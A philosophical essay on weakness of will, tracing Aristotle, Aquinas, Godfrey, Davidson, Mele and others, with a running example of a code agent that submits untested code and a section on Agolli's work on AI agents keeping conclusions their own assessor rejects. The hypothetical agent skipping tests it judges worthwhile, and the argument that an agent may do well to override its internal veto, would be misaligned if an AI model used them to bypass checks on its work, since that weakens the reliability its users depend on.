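Aquinas took his account of temptation from Aristotle, who describes reasoning about action as a "practical syllogism". One premise identifies something good, another connects it with the present situation, and the conclusion is a choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who thinks that some pleasant relaxation would be good and that reading this novel would be pleasant and relaxing. The person immediately starts to read.

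In book VII, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains how someone can act against what they know. Knowing something can mean having the knowledge or using it, and a person who is asleep, mad or drunk has knowledge without being able to use it. Aristotle thinks strong appetite puts people in a similar condition. They may still say the right words, but that doesn't show they are using their knowledge, since a drunk person can recite Empedocles. He imagines a person who holds a general opinion against tasting something, but who also thinks that everything sweet is pleasant and that this thing is sweet. If appetite is present, the person eats it.

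Aristotle seems both to agree and to disagree with Socrates. *Practical Ignorance in Moral Actions* contrasts Aristotle's remark in book III, that every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do, with his complaint in book VII that Socrates' denial of weakness contradicts the plain facts. But by the end of his discussion of weakness, Aristotle allows that Socrates was partly right, because passion doesn't overcome knowledge in the fullest sense.

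Aquinas sets out the case in the *Summa theologiae* (I-II, question 77, article 2) as a syllogism with four propositions instead of the usual three. Filled in for his own example, they are roughly these:

1. Fornication is never lawful.
2. This would be fornication.
3. Pleasure is worth pursuing.
4. This would be pleasant.

The first two propositions lead to refraining and the last two to going ahead. The weak-willed man accepts the first proposition as a general truth, and would say so if asked the next day. But passion prevents him from drawing the conclusion of the first pair, and he draws the conclusion of the second instead.

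Someone makes a similar mistake if they know that one submission in five is faulty but, when choosing, think only of how much a clean submission is worth. They have all the information they need but fail to reason from what they believe, so the narrow claim can cover their mistake. On Aquinas's account, then, the weak-willed man does not quite act against his better judgement. He has that judgement in the way a sleeper has knowledge, but the judgement he actually makes at the time favours what he does.

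Donald Davidson objected that this account leaves out the interesting case, in which a person is drawn to two real goods and has to weigh one against the other. As Jensen (2009) reports the objection in *The Error of the Passions*, Aquinas gives the weak person two one-sided arguments, one from reason and one from passion. Both are valid and their conclusions conflict, so Davidson infers that the argument from passion must have a false premise, presumably that pleasure is worth pursuing, even though pleasure surely counts for something.

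A defender of Aquinas could reply that the premise about pleasure is generally true, and that the man's mistake is to apply it to an exception. This would restore pleasure as a real good, but it still wouldn't allow for a man who has weighed everything, concludes that he should refrain, and goes ahead with that conclusion clearly in mind. Aquinas has to say that such a man is no longer using his conclusion, even if he is muttering it to himself at the time. That may often be true, but people who have given in to temptation don't always remember it that way.

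The account has a further difficulty. In *De malo*, Aquinas says that the self-controlled man has the same four propositions available as the weak man and also feels the passion, but reasons from the first pair, which includes the prohibition. If the two men know the same things and feel equally strong passions, something other than knowledge or passion must explain why only one of them kept the prohibition in view.

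### Doing wrong on purpose

Passion can't explain every sin. In the next question of the *Summa* (78), Aquinas discusses people who sin from "certain malice", meaning that they knowingly choose something evil. For example, a man may calmly plan a fraud over several months, fully aware that fraud is wrong.

Aquinas replies that even this man doesn't want evil for its own sake. He wants the money so much more than he wants to keep God's law that he is willing to do wrong to get it. Aquinas says he is ignorant too, but in a different way from other sinners. A person who sins from ignorance doesn't know that the act is bad. One who sins from passion knows this in general but fails to consider it when he acts. The malicious person knows that this act is bad, here and now, and is ignorant only of the fact that he shouldn't accept this evil for the sake of that good.

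The malicious man values things wrongly, like the code agent that valued a faulty submission at +5, but Aquinas can still call this ignorance because he can name a false belief behind it. He holds that there is a fact about what makes a human life happy, that money isn't it, and that the swindler wants happiness as much as anyone. So the swindler is wrong about how to get something he wants.

This is a consistent way to fit malice into the thesis, but the case itself offers little support for it unless the reader already accepts that everyone has the same ultimate end. If the swindler heard the whole argument about happiness, agreed with every step, and still preferred the money, as he might, Aquinas would have to say that the swindler hadn't really understood it.

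It also makes the error much harder to correct than the one in *Protagoras*. Aquinas thinks that when people sin from malice, it is commonly because of a habit, and that a bad habit makes the things that go with it look good. Godfrey of Fontaines similarly thinks that people judge the ends that suit their vices to be worth pursuing. The swindler would therefore have to change his character before the information could help him.

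### Why Godfrey thought the will can't move itself

Godfrey, who taught theology at Paris from 1285 until about 1303, held a stricter version of the thesis than Aquinas did. He tried to prove from general metaphysics that choice has to follow judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the principle that a thing can't actually have a quality ("in act") while it is merely capable of having it ("in potency"). Cold water is potentially hot, and it needs something actually hot, such as a fire, to heat it. To heat itself, it would already need to have the heat it lacks.

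A person who could want something but doesn't yet want it is in potency in the same way. If the will moved itself from not wanting to wanting, it would have to be in act and in potency at once. Godfrey accepted that animals move themselves, but only because one part of an animal moves another, and the will has no parts. So something else must move the will, and Godfrey said it is the object as the person knows it. The thought of health as good causes the sick man to want it. When he deliberates about how to recover, his conclusion that an ointment is best causes him to choose it.

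Godfrey concluded that nobody can choose against the "all things considered" judgement that ends their deliberation. To choose differently, they must reopen the deliberation and reach a new judgement. His chief opponent here, Henry of Ghent, thought the will could follow that judgement or go against it.

The metaphysical argument proves less than Godfrey wanted, even if one grants the axiom. It shows that something other than the will must move the will, but not that only a judgement about the best option can do so. The ε-greedy program described earlier satisfies the axiom even when its random-number generator moves it to take an action that its own estimates rank lower. To rule out the same possibility in people, Godfrey needs a further premise about what sort of thing can move a will. The shared model requires only that the person see it as good, and a second-best option can meet that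 condition.

Godfrey had two other arguments. The first is that if a man wants to recover and judges the ointment necessary but refuses it, he both wants and does not want to recover. This is persuasive if the ointment is the only cure. If it is only the best of three, a man who takes the second best still wants to recover, though he goes about it badly. The second argument is that if the will departed from the judgement, it would have no object, and the person would be willing without willing anything. But deliberation brings several options to mind before it settles on one, and it isn't obvious why the person could no longer want the options he rejected.

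If Godfrey is right, moral education only has to train the passions. Aquinas located some virtues, such as justice, in the will. Godfrey located all the moral virtues in the sensory appetite, the part of a person that feels desire and fear in response to what the senses present. He thought the will follows judgement by nature and needs no training to do so, while the passions need training because they interfere with judgement. His position is an extreme version of the view that bad choices originate before the choosing begins.

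### The proposition of 1285

In 1285 the masters of theology at Paris accepted the thesis that, roughly, there is no malice in the will without some error or ignorance in reason. Historians call it the *propositio magistralis*, or masters' proposition, and it comes closer than anything else in the medieval debate to the claim that all bad choices are errors. *Evil in Later Medieval Philosophy* (Kent, 2007) notes that it seemed to conflict with doctrines addressed in a 1277 decree by the bishop of Paris, and *The Problem of Moral Weakness, the Propositio Magistralis, and the Condemnation* (Eardley, 2006) discusses the problem at length.

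The Latin *malitia* can mean badness of any kind, and Kent describes the thesis as one about evil, so it should not be restricted to the cold-blooded wrongdoing that Aquinas calls certain malice. The phrase "error or ignorance" also makes the thesis weaker than "error" alone would. A man who has no false belief but fails to think of something he knows might still count as ignorant in the relevant sense, and the thesis would then cover Aquinas's weak-willed man.

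Most importantly, the word "without" leaves open whether the error causes the bad choice or the other way round. On Godfrey's theory the error has to come first, because the judgement produces the choice. Giles of Rome, another Paris theologian, held that the sinner is ignorant of the real good, but that his will is to blame for the ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giles of Rome*, his mature view was that a will already affected by malice corrupts the judgement of reason. Giles had a personal stake in such questions, because Church authorities had condemned some of his teaching in 1277. They re-examined it in 1285 and let him teach again after he had taken back only a part.

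Suppose a man wants his neighbour's tools and persuades himself that the neighbour never uses them. He has a false belief when he takes them, so both Godfrey and Giles can say that his theft involved an error. If someone corrected the belief in time, Godfrey would expect him to leave the tools alone, while Giles would expect him to find another excuse. Only Godfrey's reading supports reducing bad choices to errors, because on Giles's reading the error is a result of the bad will. The proposition could therefore be true of every bad choice and still not settle what explains them. To decide between the readings in a particular case, one would have to find out whether the error or the bad will came first, or change the belief and see whether the choice changed.

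### A ranking without numbers

Even on Godfrey's reading, the thesis is not about expected value. When Aquinas's traveller judges the taxi better than the bus, she ranks it as the better way to get something she wants as part of being happy, without assigning probabilities or amounts of value. Medieval authors knew that people deliberate about uncertain things, but they had no rule for combining how likely an outcome is with how good it is.

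Someone who correctly ranks the outcomes of submitting and testing may still submit when the risk of a fault is too high. Aquinas could call this imprudent and say that the person judged badly, but he could not say which calculation they got wrong.

It may also be impossible to put an ultimate end on a scale of utility. Suppose someone thinks that no pleasure is worth even the smallest risk of losing God. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom requires that some gamble between "God and the pleasure" and "losing God" be exactly as good to them as having God without the pleasure. For this person there is no such gamble, however favourable the odds, so a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function can't represent their preferences. Yet Aquinas would hardly think the person had made a mistake.

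The standard of error differs as well. An agent that maximises expected utility can be faultless by its own standard, whatever it wants. Aquinas and Godfrey judge a person's ranking of goods against the true human good, so for them someone who ranks money above everything and acts accordingly is in error. The masters' proposition is therefore closer to the wide claim in scope, since it includes people who value the wrong things, but closer to the narrow claim in diagnosis, since it attributes even their mistake to reason.

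### Responsibility for the judgement

If judgement determines choice, and people can't help how things look to them, it seems unfair to blame anyone for choosing badly. A thief could say that stealing looked best to him at the time. This was a serious objection for theologians who believed that God punishes sinners justly.

The usual reply is that people control their attention. Aquinas says that a person can refrain from thinking of any object. The traveller judged the taxi better because she dwelt on the crowded bus, and if she had cared more about money, she might have dwelt on the fare. Godfrey likewise held that we can dwell on the considerations that occur to us or dismiss them, so we control our choices by controlling our deliberation. In his view, this made the intellect as free as the will. The reply also suggests that the weak-willed man differs from the self-controlled one because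 he stopped thinking of the prohibition when he could have kept it in mind.

Kristinsson shows why this doesn't settle the question. Suppose a man stops thinking about the owner of the tools. If he stopped because he judged it good to stop, then that judgement determined what he attended to, and we can ask again what makes him responsible for the judgement. If he stopped without judging it good, then he didn't will it in Aquinas's sense, because to will something is to want it as good.

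The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the regress is only potential. The traveller could keep asking whether to deliberate further, but in practice she stops somewhere, perhaps because she gets impatient and jumps on a bus that happens to be there. Deliberation surely does usually end this way, but that doesn't answer Kristinsson. If impatience ended her deliberation, something other than a judgement helped to settle her choice. If she judged that it wasn't worth thinking any longer, she may have been wrong, and the question becomes whether she is responsible for that judgement.

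Giles accepted a solution that Godfrey rejected. According to Hoffmann (2020), Giles agreed that the known object moves the will, but held that the will controls which aspects of the object move it. A person looking at the tools can let their usefulness move him, or the fact that they belong to someone else. Hoffmann calls this a concession to voluntarism. It is a large concession, because the same knowledge can now lead to different choices depending on which aspects the will lets move it.

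Kristinsson suggests that the objection is mistaken about where freedom lies. Aquinas attributes free decision to intellect and will working together, and it would be odd to want a will that chose without any help from the intellect. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the intellect's control over the will makes the will unfree. It makes the whole person the author of the judgement, but it doesn't explain why this person attended to the usefulness of the tools while another person, equally well informed, attended to their owner.

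One could say that no further explanation is needed, and that people are responsible for whatever comes from their own thinking and character. Andrews argues that Aquinas accepts this only for responsibility in a general sense, as when we credit the blessed in heaven with loving God although they can't do otherwise. According to Andrews, Aquinas thinks moral praise and blame require that the person could have chosen differently in the same circumstances.

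That requirement is difficult to combine with the thesis that every bad choice comes from an error. If a judgement lies behind every shift of attention, the thesis can stand, but the chain of judgements leads back to one that the person never chose to make. If attention sometimes shifts without a judgement, blame is possible, but something other than calculation has helped to settle the choice. An explanation of where a bad choice came from could end with the unchosen judgement, which for a learned agent would presumably be a product of training. The Paris masters could not stop there, because they also had to explain why the sinner deserved punishment.

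## Acting against one's own better judgement

Aquinas's weak-willed man no longer has his better judgement in mind when he gives in. In his 1970 essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson asks how people who still have theirs in mind can intentionally act against it.

In one of Davidson's examples, a man has just relaxed in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, one night will make little difference, and getting up may spoil his sleep, so he concludes that he would do better to stay in bed. He gets up and brushes his teeth anyway, because the feeling that he ought to is too strong for him. He is weak-willed even though he acts from duty and gives up pleasure, so weakness of will can't simply be a matter of pleasure overcoming morality.

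### Three principles that seem to conflict

Davidson states the puzzle as three principles. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. If an agent wants to do *x* more than *y*, and believes it is free to do either, then it will intentionally do *x* if it intentionally does either of them.
2. If an agent judges that it would be better to do *x* than *y*, then it wants to do *x* more than *y*.
3. Some actions are weak-willed.

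The man in bed judges that staying there would be better, but he gets up. Yet by principle 2 he wants to stay more than he wants to get up, and by principle 1 he will stay if he intentionally does either.

Most people who try to solve the puzzle reject principle 2, since we often think we ought to do things we don't want to do. Davidson suspected that this objection relies on changing the meaning of a word, so that "ought" means only what the neighbours would expect, or "want" means only what is attractive on selfish grounds. He also thought the puzzle would return with any other word that could plausibly replace "want" in both principles. He admitted nobody can prove principle 3, but he wasn't willing to give it up either, so he looked for a way to keep all three.

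### Davidson's solution

He found it by considering how reasons conflict, which happens to strong-willed people too. Suppose a lie would save a life. Two sensible principles, that every lie is wrong and that every act that saves a life is right, then imply that this lie is both right and wrong.

Weather forecasting has the same problem. If the barometer falls, it will almost certainly rain, and if the sky is red at night, it almost certainly won't. On an evening with both, we can't draw both conclusions. Davidson proposes reading "almost certainly" as describing how strongly a piece of evidence supports a forecast. The falling barometer supports rain and the red sky supports a dry night, and these statements are consistent.

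He treats reasons for action in the same way. "Lying is wrong" means that an act's being a lie counts against it. In his notation, a judgement of this kind is

$$pf(a \text{ is better than } b,\; r)$$

where $pf$ stands for "prima facie" and $r$ is the consideration that favours $a$. The agent can put more and more considerations into $r$ until it contains everything the agent thinks relevant, which Davidson calls $e$. The result is the agent's judgement, all things considered, that $a$ is better. But it is still a judgement about what the reasons support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to Hercule Poirot's remark that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard. Poirot hasn't yet concluded that Mustard did it.

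The unconditional judgement is simply that $a$ is better than $b$, and Davidson thinks that someone who acts intentionally makes an unconditional judgement in favour of what they do. His first two principles are about unconditional judgements, but the weak-willed agent's better judgement is relative to $e$, so the three principles are consistent.

Li (2014), in *Davidson on Actions*, explains that the weak-willed agent draws an unconditional judgement from a competing prima facie one. For example, a man in bed judges that, all things considered, he should stay there. But he also thinks that people ought to brush their teeth, and he concludes from this alone that brushing is better.

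According to Davidson, he has broken the "principle of continence" but hasn't contradicted himself. The principle is to perform the action one judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. He had a reason for brushing his teeth but, as he sees it, no good reason for doing that instead of staying in bed. Davidson can explain why he did it anyway because he thinks that reasons are also causes, and that the reason with the strongest effect on us need not be the one we consider best.

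Davidson's account fits the agent that calculates that submitting its code is worth −2 and testing it is worth 8, and then submits. Expected utility is relative to the agent's information, so the calculation yields a conditional judgement, "given all I know, testing is better". On his account, the agent then judges unconditionally that submitting is better, perhaps because a clean submission would be worth 10.

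The agent calculated the expected value correctly and then didn't use it, so the narrow claim doesn't cover its choice. An agent that looks only at the most likely outcome relies on the same thought about a clean submission, but it never calculates the full expected value.

Davidson's account gives the wide claim some support, because his weak-willed agent does make a wrong valuation. It judges that submitting is better when it isn't. On his account, everyone who intentionally does the worse thing judges at that moment that it is better, which is close to what Socrates said. But the wrong valuation also needs an explanation. The agent had correctly assessed all its reasons, yet it drew its conclusion from just one of them, and something other than that assessment must have caused it to do so.

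Critics object that some people act against their better judgement in a way Davidson rules out. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early the next day. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he doesn't and that it would be best to abstain, but adds, "Still, I'm drinking." Davidson has to say that Sam, like Poirot, has only judged where his reasons point. But there is no sign that Sam has anything left to conclude. If his case is possible as Bratman describes it, at least one of Davidson's first two principles is false. The wide claim is then much harder to defend, because Sam has made no judgement in favour of drinking that could be the error.

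### Hare and the insincere judgement

R. M. Hare would have said that Sam doesn't mean it. He argued that value judgements are meant to guide conduct, and that they can do this only if they answer the question "What shall I do?" The answer has to be a command to oneself, such as "Let me abstain". Sincerely accepting such a command means obeying it when the time comes, if one can. So a person who could abstain now but doesn't has not sincerely judged that he ought to.

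That leaves Hare with two explanations of apparent weakness. One is that the person can't act otherwise, as he thought was true of Medea, who was overcome by fury. The other is that the person uses "ought" in inverted commas, to report what most people would say they ought to do.

Both things happen, but neither seems to fit an example from J. L. Austin. The dessert at a dinner is divided into one portion per person, and Austin is tempted to take two, and does. He doesn't snatch them or wolf them down, and he remarks that we often give in to temptation calmly, "and even with finesse". He seems able to stop at one, and he might well believe that he should, for his own sake as well as his colleagues'.

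Hare defended his view partly by arguing that if value judgements had no necessary connection with action, thinking something best and not doing it would be no odder than thinking a stone the roundest in the vicinity and picking up another. This is a good objection to the view that judgement and action are unrelated, but it doesn't show that people always act on their value judgements. They may do so as a rule, and be irrational when they don't.

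If Hare is right, a code agent that could have tested its code but submitted it untested must really have judged submitting better, whatever figures it had computed. Every bad choice that an agent was free to avoid would then be a mistake in judgement. But this follows from how Hare defines sincere judgement. He calls it analytic, or true by definition, that people who think they ought to do something will do it if they can. So his view, like reading preferences directly off choices, protects the wide claim only by making it true by definition.

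Classical economic theory has a similar limit. Nora Heinzelmann, a contributor to The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, points out that the theory takes it as an axiom that preference, choice and expected value agree. It can describe a woman who plans to skip dessert and then, at dinner, comes to value the dessert more than a good night's sleep, but not one who orders the dessert while telling her friends that she really prefers the sleep. An economist has to say that either her order or her remark doesn't reflect what she prefers.

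### Watson on weakness and compulsion

Gary Watson (1977) accepted that people act against their better judgement but doubted that they do so freely. Alfred Mele reconstructs Watson's argument in *Weakness of the Will* (2005). Suppose a woman judges that she shouldn't have another drink, chooses not to, and then has one. The question is why she didn't resist.

- She can't have chosen not to resist. According to Watson, that would mean she had changed her mind about what was best, and then she would not be acting against her judgement.
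- She can't have thought that resisting wasn't worth the effort, because her judgement already implied that it was.
- She may have underestimated how much effort it would take, but that is a different fault from weakness.

Watson concludes that the weak drinker was unable to resist her desire, which makes it unclear how she differs from someone with a compulsion. He suggests that a person with normal self-control could have resisted the weak drinker's desire but not a compulsive one. On his view, she is at fault for never having developed that normal capacity.

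On this account, weakness of will is a lack of skill. The drinker's judgement is correct and she doesn't change it, so she hasn't miscalculated. A defender of the wide claim could reply that an agent that couldn't do anything else didn't choose at all, so weakness is no counterexample to a claim about choices. But this defends the claim by narrowing it. If a code agent kept submitting because it lacked the means to stop itself, its designer would still have a problem that better estimates or better values wouldn't solve.

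Mele rejects the first step of Watson's argument. He imagines Alex, a boy whose friend proposes that they become blood brothers. Alex decides it would be best to go through with it and moves a knife towards his palm. As the blade gets close he stops, because he hates the idea of cutting himself. He has chosen to stop resisting his aversion, yet he still thinks it would be best to make the cut, and he is annoyed with himself for not doing it. Mele sees nothing incoherent in this story, and Watson gives no argument that it is incoherent.

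He also points out that someone who was unable to do the best thing was not necessarily compelled to do what they did. A man on a diet who orders the steak might have been unable to order the salad but still able to order the hamburger.

### Mele on the strength of desires

Mele's own explanation rests on the claims that we normally judge what is best by evaluating the things we want, and that how strongly we want them doesn't always match that evaluation. A reward that is close, or that we picture vividly, attracts us more without necessarily seeming any better. People can also make a reward less tempting without learning anything new about it, for instance by imagining a slice of chocolate pie as a wedge of chewing tobacco.

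Socrates challenged his opponents to say what moves the drinker if it isn't a mistake about amounts. Mele answers that a drinker can judge the amounts correctly and still be moved too little by a distant pain. In both accounts, drinking brings 5 units of pleasure now and 8 units of pain the next day. Socrates' drinker drinks because the pain looks like only 4 the evening before. Mele's drinker sees that it is 8 and judges that he shouldn't drink, but he drinks anyway because a pain that far away moves him only as much as a near pain of 4 would. Correcting the estimate would stop Socrates' drinker but not Mele's, whose estimate is already right and who would do better to put the bottle out of sight.

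On this account, weakness of will is not a miscalculation, because the strength of a desire, unlike an estimate, isn't a statement about anything and so can't be false. If that strength can make an agent choose against its own evaluation, it is a non-calculative element, which can't exist if the wide claim is true.

One way to resist this is to argue that an agent driven by a desire so out of line with its judgement is not acting freely. Mele replies that few desires are irresistible, and that people have many techniques for changing how strong their desires are. But people's frequent success with these techniques doesn't prove that this person could have used them on this occasion, which is what Watson doubted. Another way is to say that the strength of a desire is itself a valuation, though a cruder one than the agent's considered judgement. A defender of the wide claim could then blame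 this valuation for the bad choice. But this would only rename the desire's strength unless something in the agent really computes it as an estimate of value.

### When the judgement is the mistake

All of this assumes that the agent would have done better to follow its judgement. In 1974 Jonathan Bennett drew attention to a case in Mark Twain's novel *Huckleberry Finn* where that seems false. Huck is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in, mainly because Jim is legally Miss Watson's property, but when he has the chance, he can't bring himself to do it.

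Huck acts against his better judgement and does the right thing. His judgement was poor partly because it left out a great deal, including his affection for Jim. In a less dramatic example from Nomy Arpaly, Emily has always thought she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, and she discounts her growing sadness and restlessness. The work doesn't suit her, and she has good reasons to leave. One day she leaves on impulse, against her judgement. Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally, since leaving fits more of her beliefs and desires than staying. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," Arpaly writes, and it has no special authority over the rest.

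Emily's choice to leave was a good one, and the serious mistake was in the judgement she ignored, that she had more reason to stay. The usual reply is that her thinking was still defective, because leaving made no sense given that judgement, however well it turned out. This seems right as a criticism of how she reached her decision, but our question is about bad choices.

It matters why such an agent departs from its judgement. A program that occasionally selects a random action will sometimes depart from a bad estimate by luck. Emily's restlessness, by contrast, was a response to the things that made chemistry wrong for her, even though she didn't count them as reasons.

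Alison McIntyre, who used Huck's case in 1990 to argue that weak-willed action can be rational, asked in a 2006 paper what is irrational about weakness of will. She adopts Richard Holton's definition of weakness as giving up a resolution too readily. Someone who does this has tried and failed to manage their own future behaviour, which is always a defect, but McIntyre doesn't think it always makes them irrational. Holton's example is a person who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If he gives in and drinks, his self-management has failed, but keeping the resolution would have been much more foolish.

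McIntyre also compares two people who give up a sensible resolution. One still thinks she should have kept it. The other persuades himself that it was never a good idea, so he no longer acts against his judgement. If acting against one's judgement were the main fault, he would be the more rational one, and anyone about to give in would have an incentive to make excuses. McIntyre thinks the person who gives in without deceiving herself has usually done better.

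The code example supports her. Suppose two agents resolve to test their code but then submit it untested. One still puts the probability of a fault at 0.2, so by its own estimates it has lost 10 in expected value. The other lowers its estimate to 0.02 just before submitting, so its belief-action gap is zero. But it has made the same bad choice, and it now also has a false belief that may lead it to skip the test again.

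### AI agents that keep conclusions they judge unjustified

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) examines a similar conflict among an agent's beliefs. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify this. In Agolli's example, an agent studies the source code of a software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error. This time the warning is misleading, but the agent can't tell. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, while the agent still believes its conclusion.

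One proposal is that an agent should always drop a conclusion it judges unjustified, a rule that a designer can build in as a veto. Agolli points out that consistency doesn't require the veto, because the agent could also become consistent by giving up that judgement. Some philosophers think the warning removes the agent's justification for its conclusion, some think the agent should change its misled judgement instead, and others think it can be reasonable to hold both at once.

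Agolli adapts a better argument for the veto from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. An agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones can either keep its conclusions whatever the warnings say or drop them every time. If most warnings are right, dropping the conclusions works better. The argument needs a premise that Agolli calls No Discrimination, which is that the agent can't have any way of telling accurate warnings from misleading ones that would do better overall than always giving in. This is plausible for human beings. Lasonen-Aarnio observes that a climber who double-checked her equipment only after making a mistake would have to be sensitive to a mistake she hadn't noticed.

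The premise fails if one part of an agent is sensitive to errors that another part misses. Suppose the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion uses an internal signal, such as a level of confidence, that tends to be present when the reasoning was sound. Suppose also that the assessing part has no access to this signal and no record of how well the keeping process has done. Agolli calls such an agent dissociated. The paper cites experiments in which language models held information about their own errors that they did not report, but Agolli grants that nobody has shown a current system to be fully dissociated. Most of the experiments concern whether a model's answer was correct, not whether its reasoning was sound.

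Agolli's worked example has 1,000 cases in which an agent has received a warning. The agent's conclusion is ill-founded in 900 of them and well-founded in 100. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores +1, keeping an ill-founded one scores −1, and dropping either scores 0. Keeping every conclusion therefore scores −800 and dropping every one scores 0, so the veto is the right policy for an agent with no signal about which conclusions are well-founded.

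The agent could instead have a signal that is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 good conclusions and 45 bad ones, and scores +50. The premise is false for this agent, and always giving in is no longer its best policy.

Agolli then gives the assessing part its own cue, such as a favourable result from a fallible check. This part approves a conclusion when the cue is present and rejects it otherwise.

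| Signal | Assessor's cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 38 | 1 | kept and approved |
| present | absent | 57 | 44 | kept but judged unjustified |
| absent | present | 2 | 19 | dropped though approved |
| absent | absent | 3 | 836 | dropped and judged unjustified |

The assessor is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but the veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the assessor rejects. The assessor is wrong in 57 of those, so the veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37. Because the assessor is most likely to be wrong when it disagrees with the agent, its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it should be able to overrule the agent.

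The numbers are invented and establish only that such an agent is possible. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent concludes that someone paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. Here the agent should drop the conclusion. The conflict looks the same in both examples, so a designer can't tell from the conflict alone which side to correct. Rewarding agreement between the two sides doesn't help either, because an assessor can earn the reward by approving whatever the agent keeps.

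### From belief to action

Agolli's argument is about what an agent should believe, and an agent that keeps a belief against its own assessment hasn't yet done anything against its better judgement. In the worked example, the agent scores +1 for reporting a well-founded conclusion and −1 for reporting one that isn't. It can also check a conclusion first, which subtracts 0.2 from its score, and report it only if it passes. For the 101 disputed conclusions, reporting without checking scores 57 − 44 = 13, and checking first scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 that the assessor approved, checking gains less than the 0.2 it subtracts. So the agent does best to keep the disputed beliefs but check them before reporting them. It is akratic in what it believes, but it takes its doubts into account when it acts. Agolli therefore gives self-assessment more authority over risky actions than over beliefs.

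The arithmetic can nevertheless be applied to action. Let $\pi$ be the proportion of cases in which going against the assessment would turn out well, $v$ the gain when it does, and $w$ the loss when it doesn't. Following the signal is better than always giving in if

$$\frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{turns out well})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{turns out badly})} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,w}{\pi\,v}.$$

In Agolli's example the right-hand side is 9. The signal is 19 times as likely in a well-founded case as in an ill-founded one, so it is good enough.

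For the code agent, submitting instead of testing gains 2 if the code is clean and loses 58 if it has a fault. If 80% of programs are clean, the right-hand side is 7.25, so a signal as good as Agolli's would again be good enough. An agent might always judge testing better, because its judgement takes into account only that one program in five has a fault, yet submit whenever the signal is present, which happens in 77% of cases. It would average about 8.9, whereas an agent that followed the same judgement would get 8. If only one program in ten were clean, however, the right-hand side would be 261, and a signal that justified keeping a belief would be far too weak to justify submitting the code.

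Unlike Huck, the agent that computes −2 and 8 and submits regardless averages −2, because whether it departs from its judgement doesn't depend on whether the code has a fault. If it submitted only when it had the signal, it would be more like Huck, and the remedy would be to improve its judgement rather than enforce it. If the part that judges had access to the signal, it would value submitting at about 9.2 in those cases, and the conflict would disappear.

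## The view that several valuation systems compete for control

In Agolli's example, one part of an agent keeps conclusions that another part rejects. Several psychologists and philosophers think something similar happens when people give in to temptation. On their view, what people do depends on which of several valuations wins, and these may come from different times or different systems in the brain. People therefore don't make a single calculation, but they also have no separate will that could overrule their judgement.

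### How a preference can reverse by itself

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, traces temptation to the way people and animals discount rewards that they have to wait for. On his account, value falls with delay roughly according to the formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is what the reward would be worth immediately, $D$ is the delay, and $k$ sets how steep the discounting is. A graph of $V$ against $D$ is a hyperbola, hence the name "hyperbolic discounting".

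Suppose $k$ is 1 per day, and a person can have either 50 units after $t$ days or 100 units after $t + 3$ days.

| Days until the earlier reward ($t$) | Present value of the 50 | Present value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

Ten days before the 50 is due, the person plans to wait for the 100. Two days before it is due they are indifferent, and after that they prefer the 50. They have learned nothing about either reward in the meantime, but over those last two days the value of the 50 triples, while the value of the 100 rises by only half.

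Exponential discounting, which economists traditionally regard as rational, never produces such a reversal. Its formula is $V = A\,\delta^{D}$, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The 100 is then worth $2\delta^3$ times as much as the 50, whatever $t$ is. If $\delta$ is 0.8, the person always slightly prefers the 100. If it is 0.75, they always prefer the 50. Even an extremely impatient exponential discounter doesn't switch preferences just because time has passed.

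The reversal leaves people open to exploitation. Ten days ahead, someone who owns the 50 would pay 1 unit to exchange it for the 100. On the day itself, they would pay another unit to change back. They end up with the 50 they started with, but have paid 2 units.

Ainslie describes such a person as in "limited warfare" with themselves, because the self that plans has reason to restrict the choices of the self that will be tempted. Early experiments found that even pigeons and rats can learn an action whose only effect is to prevent their own later change of preference. The formula can explain this without assuming that pigeons have much foresight. For an animal with the values in the table, removing the 50 from the later choice raises the value of its prospects from 4.5 to 7.1, so reward can train the animal to remove it. An exponential discounter would gain nothing by removing it. Monterosso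 and Ainslie (2006), in *The behavioral economics of will in recovery from addiction*, note that many researchers have looked for a cause of addiction in such temporary preferences.

It isn't obvious what mistake the person in the table makes. They know throughout how large the rewards are and when each will arrive, and at every moment they prefer the one with the higher present value. So the narrow claim doesn't cover their choice. The wide claim covers it if valuing 50 now above 100 in three days is wrong. But the losing trades show only that the person's two preferences are inconsistent, not which one to give up, so a defender of the wide claim needs some further reason to side with the planner.

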